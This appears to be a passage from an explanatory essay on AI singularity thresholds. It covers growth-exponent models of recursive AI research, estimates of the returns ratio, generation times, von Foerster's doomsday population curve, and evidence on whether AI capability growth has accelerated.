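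Averaging adds another problem. If the nine values are the chances that AI will achieve nine separate abilities, and AGI requires them all, the chance of AGI cannot exceed the smallest value, 0.5. If the abilities were also independent, the chance of AGI would be the product of the nine values, about 0.14. If all nine values instead concern the single hypothesis that AGI will come, Bayes' rule, rather than an average, should combine the evidence into one probability. Although Bayes' rule is a theorem, its result is no more objective than the numbers that go into it.

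### Where the values come from

| Proposal | Level | Source of the value | Change expected there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Above a human | Comparison with people | Human era ends soon afterwards |
| Good | Far above the cleverest person | Comparison with people | Machines design better machines |
| Solomonoff, F | About 10,000 human-level machines | Size of a profession | Computing progress doubles in speed |
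| Solomonoff, G | At least 100 times the profession | Growth model, cut off before infinity | A century of science in a year |
| Kurzweil | A year's machines equal a billion humanities | Hardware estimates | Profound disruption, with no reason for the value |
| Kendiukhov, weak | Above human intelligence | Comparison with people | AI takes over its own engineering |
| Kendiukhov, strong | Infinity | Limit of an equation | Every finite level already passed |
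| Morris and colleagues | Better than all humans | Comparison with people | None specified |
| Burnell and colleagues | 99th percentile in ten faculties | Comparison with people | None specified |
| Genewein and colleagues | Above tens of thousands of experts | Size of a research field | None tied to the value |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | Above expert teams, with self-improvement | Comparison with people and a growth condition | Self-improvement, by definition |
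| Lara and colleagues | None (0.834 is a probability) | Probabilities assigned by the authors | None |

Good, Solomonoff and Kendiukhov give the clearest reasons for expecting a change at a particular level, and all three base them on who does the research. Their arguments imply that comparing AI with the people who build AI and computers matters much more than comparing it with the cleverest person in every field or the combined brains of humanity. None of the three derived the level from observation, and only Kendiukhov's equations change abruptly when AI reaches it. Kendiukhov doubts that the real transition would be so sudden. If AI speeds up its own development earlier, growth will start to accelerate before AI reaches any of these human levels.

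## Thresholds in how fast capability feeds its own growth

A growth threshold does not depend on where people fall on the scale. It is a condition on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. The simplest equation for this kind of feedback is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p is the strength of the feedback. When p is 0, capability rises at a constant rate, however capable AI already is. When p is 1, twice the capability brings twice the rate, which gives exponential growth. When p is above 1, twice the capability brings more than twice the rate.

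Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| Year | A when p = 0.8 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three columns are close together in the first year but soon diverge because their doubling times differ. At p = 1, every doubling takes just over eight months. At p = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. At p = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of five years.

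The threshold lies in p, and no value of A is special. For example, all three curves reach A = 54.6, the one for p = 1.2 in the third year, the one for p = 1 after four years, and the one for p = 0.8 in the seventh year. A threshold of A = 54.6 would therefore count all three as singularities, even though the slowest curve's percentage growth rate falls throughout.

The singularity can be far off even when p is above 1. With p = 1.01 and the same k, A takes 100 years to go to infinity.

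### The economics behind the exponent

Much of the recent work on the exponent starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Toby Ord sets it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the model is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The number β is above 0, because people find the easiest ideas first. If β = 0.3 and the number of researchers stays constant, technology's percentage growth rate falls by about 19% each time its level doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has therefore required more and more research.

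AI changes this because it can supply the labour. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing power. Efficiency has a true zero, so this choice also avoids most of the trouble over scales. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, then L = CA, and doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

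dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. A higher A speeds growth by enlarging the workforce (λ) and slows it by making the remaining ideas harder to find (β). So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, p is 1.3 and r is 2.

Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes AI four times as efficient, so four times as many AI researchers can carry out the next doubling, which needs only twice as much work. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

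In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), even AI that does all the research produces no intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. The paper thus disagrees with I. J. Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

r and p always fall on the same side of their thresholds, but r does not measure how strongly growth accelerates. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.03, r would still be 2, but p would be only 1.03.

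Ord notes that the derivation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It may understate what could happen, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that treating the amount of labour as a substitute for its quality implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

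### A comparison with nuclear fission

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated intelligence explosions with the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), has compared this kind of threshold with the one in a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further splits each split causes on average, not on how many neutrons there are at the start. If the average is 0.99, a reaction that begins with a million splits dwindles to about 43 after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, a single split leads to about 21,000 in the thousandth generation.

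The comparison is inexact because a chain reaction above its threshold grows exponentially, whereas AI with r above 1 would grow faster than exponentially. But fission also shows how a level can matter indirectly. A small lump of uranium loses too large a share of its neutrons through its surface to sustain a reaction, while a larger lump loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the mass at which each split causes, on average, one more. It varies with the lump's shape and purity, and it matters only because of its effect on the neutrons.

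### When a level would matter

AI's share of research labour could play a similar part to critical mass. The derivation of p assumed that AI does all the research, but at present people do much of it. A simplified illustration, which is not an estimate, shows the effect of mixing the two. Let H be the labour that people supply and A the labour that AI supplies, in the same units, and suppose that either can do any of the work. With H and computing power fixed,

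dA/dt = k(H + A)^λ A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k(H + A)^λ A^(−β). If s = A/(H + A) is AI's share of research labour, then a 1% rise in A raises total labour by only s%, because H has not changed. The extra labour raises the growth rate by λs%, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β%. The growth rate therefore falls while s is below β/λ and rises once s is above it. This critical share equals 1/r, which is one half when β = 0.3 and λ = 0.6.

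| AI labour per unit of human labour | AI's share | Percentage growth rate (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 82 |
| 1 | 50% | 72 |
| 4 | 80% | 82 |
| 10 | 91% | 100 |

The growth rate is lowest when AI does half of the research. It rises gradually from there and returns to its earlier value only when AI does ten times as much research as people. If r is below 1, the critical share is above 100%, so growth never speeds up.

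No fixed score on a capability measure corresponds to this threshold, since a company with twice as many researchers would need twice as much labour from its AI to reach the same share. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor substitute, because it leaves out choosing research goals and checking results.

Tadepalli's equations give the same critical share in one special case, where AI can do so many of the tasks that people work alongside it on the same ones. Kendiukhov's model has a sharper threshold, because p jumps from 1 to 2 when AI takes over the whole job from its human engineers at once. When human and AI labour add together, the change is gradual.

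### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the extra research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This means λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

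Tadepalli estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so r is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table gives 1/r, the formula from the simplified illustration.

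| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range | Critical AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in several fields | none given | 1–4 | 25–100% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never reached |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
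| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The inputs are also weak. Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark with openly available models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price decline implies a 3.2-fold efficiency gain a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Because this estimate relies on a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while most of the staff data start in late 2022.

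The estimate of r also depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but laboratories also spend heavily on computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew faster than staff did, total effort grew more than 2.4-fold and r is lower. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to weight each input by its share of spending, which the companies don't publish. They assume that both effort and efficiency tripled each year, which puts r at exactly 1.

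### Tasks that only people can do

A single ratio also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a growing share of the tasks but never all of them, and progress on one task cannot fully make up for slow work on another. Acceleration then requires both that AI become more efficient quickly enough, which is the condition with the estimate of 1.07, and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same computing power is spread over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

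To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Roughly 46% of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. The distribution of METR's task lengths suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting ratio, which must also exceed 1 for an explosion, is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This calculation uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, so no particular horizon in hours marks the start of an explosion. It assumes that AI research resembles METR's tasks, but Naam's comparison with the companies' internal data suggests that real research is much harder for AI.

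Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

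The model leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, which might choose far more productive experiments. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Limits on computing power

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited computing power and data among the things that may slow the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips could have many more ideas but be unable to test many more of them.

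How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from how laboratories adjusted their spending as the relative prices of labour and computing power changed. Their results were inconclusive, with estimates ranging from almost no substitution between the two to easy substitution. If there is almost no substitution, extra AI labour soon adds nothing, so the software loop cannot produce runaway growth, whatever the historical value of r.

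A related problem is that some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

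Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast at first, but even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also consider an acceleration confined to narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, which could keep the software loop going without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

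Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that how much AI speeds up any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. A high benchmark score is mainly evidence about the first two.

Other feedback loops could relieve the shortage of chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. For instance, if the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and two economic loops each added 0.2, the total of 1.1 would exceed the threshold, although no single loop would. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the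 research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. However, the loops that run through chips and the wider economy are slower than the software loop, so passing the threshold through them could bring years of gradual acceleration before anything people would call an explosion.

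### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to test for the growth threshold. Based on Epoch AI's data, gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. If r is 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

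The 15% figure depends on the unit Epoch chose. If Epoch doubled the number of points between any two models, the requirement would fall to about 7.5% per point, but the measured gain per point would also fall by about half, so the comparison between them would not change.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited software engineers. Over the next 16 points, productivity rose fourfold if Anthropic's engineers answered a survey accurately, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research.

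An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. Using the same model, Naam concludes that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the requirement is a 15% gain per ECI point, the current gain is only 1.5–3%. Naam argues that progress has not visibly accelerated, that maintaining its pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing as ideas become harder to find.

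The last of these arguments is consistent with the simplified illustration, in which AI could do a large and growing amount of research while the growth rate stayed flat or fell, as long as its share was below the critical value. But growth would look much the same shortly before the threshold, which weakens the argument from the lack of visible acceleration. A loop that is five times too weak today could become strong enough if AI learned to do the tasks that now hold research back. Naam accepts that breakthroughs could change the outlook and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

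Writing for METR in July (2026), two people who co-wrote the economics paper examined the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, training runs and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these reasons and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided, but he doubts the answer matters much in practice because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

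### Infinite growth and generation time

Even if p is above 1, capability may not go to infinity. The growth equation assumes that a system improves continuously and uses each gain immediately. Real improvement comes in rounds, since somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with nuclear chain reactions and the spread of diseases.

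Suppose p = 2, k = 1 a year and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one year. If instead each round takes a year and adds A² to the current value, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place, each adding a finite amount.

Capability can therefore become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. This could happen in Solomonoff's model of AI researchers who work on ever faster computers, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before (two years, one year, six months and so on), so infinitely many doublings take only four years in total.

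For a singularity, the generation time has to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If generations took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit. More than 12,000 generations would pass by the end of the tenth year, and the number would still be finite at every later date. If they took 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that successive generations of machines produce a singularity if their speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

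Ord states the result as a theorem. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The durations of all the rounds, added together without end, come to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the rounds, added together without end, exceed every finite level.

Both conditions must hold. Enormous improvements in each round are not sufficient if the rounds don't shorten fast enough. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, even adding the same amount to A in every round is sufficient.

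Doubling time can shrink while generation time stays the same, so one cannot substitute for the other. In the example with one-year rounds, A grows by a larger factor each round, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each round still takes a year and A never becomes infinite. Similarly, a laboratory that released a new model every six months might report ever shorter doubling times without shortening its training cycle.

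Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology may take decades. The shortest of these improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same.

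A minimum generation time would keep computing speed in Solomonoff's model from reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, a total of three years and nine months. From then on, there are four doublings a year, so growth becomes exponential again, at sixteenfold a year. After ten years, computing speed is about 537 million times its starting value, whereas the original model reached infinity after four years.

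Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through similar phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as AI approaches some limit on intelligence or efficiency. The threshold at p = 1 still separates growth that speeds up from growth that doesn't, but nothing becomes infinite in this account, so crossing the threshold no longer guarantees a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

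Very fast progress does not require crossing this threshold either. If AI made every part of the research process ten times as fast, k would be ten times as large and p would stay the same. Companies would make a decade's progress every year, though the curve would keep the same shape.

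## Whether data could show that a singularity is under way

When the growth exponent p is above 1, the growth equation implies a date at which the curve becomes infinite. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated such a date for the human population in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". People can now compare their forecast with more than sixty years of later population figures.

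### Von Foerster's equation

Crowding slows the growth of most species. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception because they communicate and cooperate, so a denser population would have more opportunities to collaborate and might grow ever faster. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the model in a form where growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population, which is the growth equation with p = 2.

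Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. With the values given in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the result is

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The margin of error was about five years. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

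| Date | Population from the equation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1693 | 0.57 billion | 0.58 billion |
| July 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The equation predicted population well for decades. Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found it more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers. The follow-ups listed on Umpleby's website include two articles in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

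Accounts differ on when the equation failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s and SciTechDaily to around 1993, while Willms says the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Part of the disagreement may come from whether people look at the population or its growth rate. The equation requires the growth rate to double each time the time left before the predicted date halves, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1993. The actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population was ahead of the curve by then and took about thirty years to fall behind it. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on course long after the growth rate had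 stopped rising.

The equation was also based on the wrong cause of the population boom. The demographer Dean Spears attributes the boom mainly to falling death rates, especially among children, and death rates could not keep falling at that pace. Birth rates then fell to just under half their 1960 level.

Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns this kind of growth into a straight line that reaches zero at the date of the singularity. The points from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko therefore added one constant, 32 years, to the equation:

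N(t) = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

With the constant, the denominator cannot reach zero, so the population peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The equation's results with and without the constant differ by only 3% for 1900 and 10% for 1960. The estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used typically differed from their curve by about 7%, so the data available in 1960 could hardly have distinguished a singularity from a peak. Yakovenko's peak may be wrong too, since the population has already reached about 8.3 billion. However, he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' estimates.

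The date at which the curve becomes infinite is also less stable than it once seemed. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years. But when Yakovenko fitted a similar curve to the period before 1700, the curve became infinite in the year 3130. Growth accelerated after that period, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the date moved 1,100 years earlier.

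### Which measures can show an infinity

AI capability can't be counted the way people can, so anyone looking for signs of a singularity in AI data must first choose a measure of capability. The same progress can be exponential on one measure and linear on another, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that the choice of measure often makes no difference to whether there is a singularity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too.

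If a measure of AI capability becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. A measure that passes 10, 100, 1,000 and every higher power of ten before that date has a base-10 logarithm that passes 1, 2, 3 and every higher whole number before the same date. If one researcher plots the time horizon in hours and another plots it in doublings, they will therefore disagree about the shape of progress, but they must agree on whether the time horizon becomes infinite and when.

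Other pairs of measures do not have this property. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI agent fails in 5% of its working hours, and its developers lower this rate by one percentage point every year.

| Year | Hours without a failure | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 1 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 2 | 97% | 33 hours |
| 3 | 98% | 50 hours |
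| 4 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column has a singularity in year 5, when the only change is that the agent stops making mistakes at one kind of work. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had infinities at the centre and at the edge, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge, unlike the one at the centre, came only from the choice of coordinates.

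METR's time horizon is similar to a mean time between failures and can mislead in the same way. An agent with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection at any length, but might still be unable to learn continually, learn from few examples or be creative. Another system could also be far better than that agent at the same kinds of task, solving harder ones with less computing power. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so a longer horizon is unlikely to bring the rapidly falling generation times that a singularity needs.

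Most economic models of self-improvement use the efficiency of AI, a measure with a related weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In fields without such checks, performance might level off even if computing power were unlimited. Efficiency could then go to infinity while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

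### What a finite stretch of data leaves open

Even with the right measure, Ord finds that no finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude a singularity unless people assume a form for the equation. The reason lies in how long capability takes to become infinite. If progress has the speed f(A) at each level A, a small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A). The total is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

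taken from today's level to infinity. There is a singularity if this total is finite. But the data cover only the levels that AI has already reached, and the total depends on all the levels above them.

For example, suppose researchers have measured the speed of capability growth, without any error, as f(A) = A² a year at every level from 1 to 100. Capability takes 0.99 years to rise from 1 to 100. If the same rule continues, it becomes infinite 0.01 years later. If the speed is instead 100A from level 100 onwards, growth becomes exponential and capability is finite at every date. Both rules give the same speed at level 100, so researchers could not tell from the data which one growth would follow.

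It is just as easy to wrongly rule out a singularity. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a speed of f(A) = √A per year until it reaches 100. This takes 18 years, and the percentage growth rate falls throughout. If f(A) = A²/1,000 from then on, capability becomes infinite ten years later.

These examples involve a sudden change of rule, but a smooth rule can also mislead. When f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The growth exponent measured at any level would be above 1 (about 1.1 at A = 22,000), so anyone who assumed the simple growth equation would wrongly announce a singularity.

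Ord also gives an example in monthly growth rates. Suppose that capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continues, capability never becomes infinite. It grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, reaching about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and about three trillion times after two. Growth rates of 10%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 25% and 50% at monthly intervals rise more slowly at first, but they lie on a curve that becomes infinite one month after the last of them.

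Ord would still count an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. It also matters how the exponent has been changing and how far developers can shorten the generation time. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers. A generation time that had stopped falling would be a sign that growth was not heading for infinity, at least for the time being, though progress could still be dangerously fast.

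### Has AI progress accelerated?

It is easier to tell whether progress has sped up than whether it will become infinite. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

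A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured how far its predictions missed the later results. It then added one more data point to the fit and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each fit's last data point.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures. A pair of straight lines predicted the results best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no external tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions.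 Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Two straight lines would be expected if developers had found a better technique once and then continued at a new steady pace, which would not lead to a singularity. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Curves that give similar forecasts for the next six months can give completely different ones for the next ten years.

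In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and the time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, a month before the time horizon sped up but five months after the ECI did. Reasoning models could therefore explain the ECI's acceleration only if the April estimate is too early.

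The change may instead come from the tests. Lewis argues that newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, and this could make steady progress look faster. In METR's collection, about a quarter of the tasks are very short single actions, while most of the rest require many actions in a row. If an agent's success rate on a single action rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%. METR's scores began to accelerate at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks.

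In support of this, Lewis found that the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by about 25% when the short tasks it failed are marked as successes. A better record should not lower the horizon, but it does here because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

The mathematics index has a similar join. Its one benchmark from before 2024 separates models 30–40% less sharply than the later ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis's explanation predicts this result, but Epoch AI's also accounts for it, so WeirdML can't show which is right. The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because they may all have the same fault. They also concentrate on programming and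 mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

Researchers could settle the matter by giving models from before and after 2024 a set of tests that all separate models equally sharply. Lewis thinks such a set would be very hard to build.

### A date that rests on one series

Epoch AI's test on unseen data guards against an error that Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, demonstrates half in jest. In February 2026, Pedersen collected five series:

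- scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge
- the amount of AI text that a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in models unexpectedly

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of the five series and looked for the single date of infinity that best fitted them all, but found none. The fit kept improving as the date moved later, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series well. Any date the method reported would have been the end of the search range Pedersen had set.

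Pedersen then let a series count toward the date only if its fit was best at some finite date. Only the series on papers about emergence met this condition, and its fit gave a Tuesday in 2034 for the singularity. The date depends on that series alone, so when a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, correcting them left the date the same to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit perfectly.

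Pedersen points out that the only series that bends towards infinity measures researchers' excitement, not the capability of machines. The rule for choosing series would be a flaw even in a more serious study, because it excludes every series that shows no sign of a singularity. A single series that happens to bend is therefore enough to produce a date.

### Economic signs

World output also once appeared to be heading for infinity. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 lie almost perfectly on a curve of the form C/(t₀ − t)², which goes to infinity as t approaches t₀. An economist testing for accelerating growth in the early 1970s would have found evidence of it in estimates covering almost two thousand years.

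In a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should show if information technology were about to cause explosive growth, rather than extending a past trend. The answer depends on how easily computing replaces other things. If the price of computing falls by 10% and people buy 20% more of it, spending on it rises by 8%, and computing takes up a growing part of the economy. If they buy only 5% more, spending falls by 5.5%, and sectors with slower productivity growth come to dominate. The same reasoning applies to companies that replace workers with machines.

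| Statistic | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on information goods | A rising share of all spending | No clear shift |
| Productivity | Accelerating growth | No |
| Wages | Accelerating growth | No |
| Capital compared with output | An accelerating rise | No |
| Capital's share of income | A rise | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | A rise | Yes, slowly |

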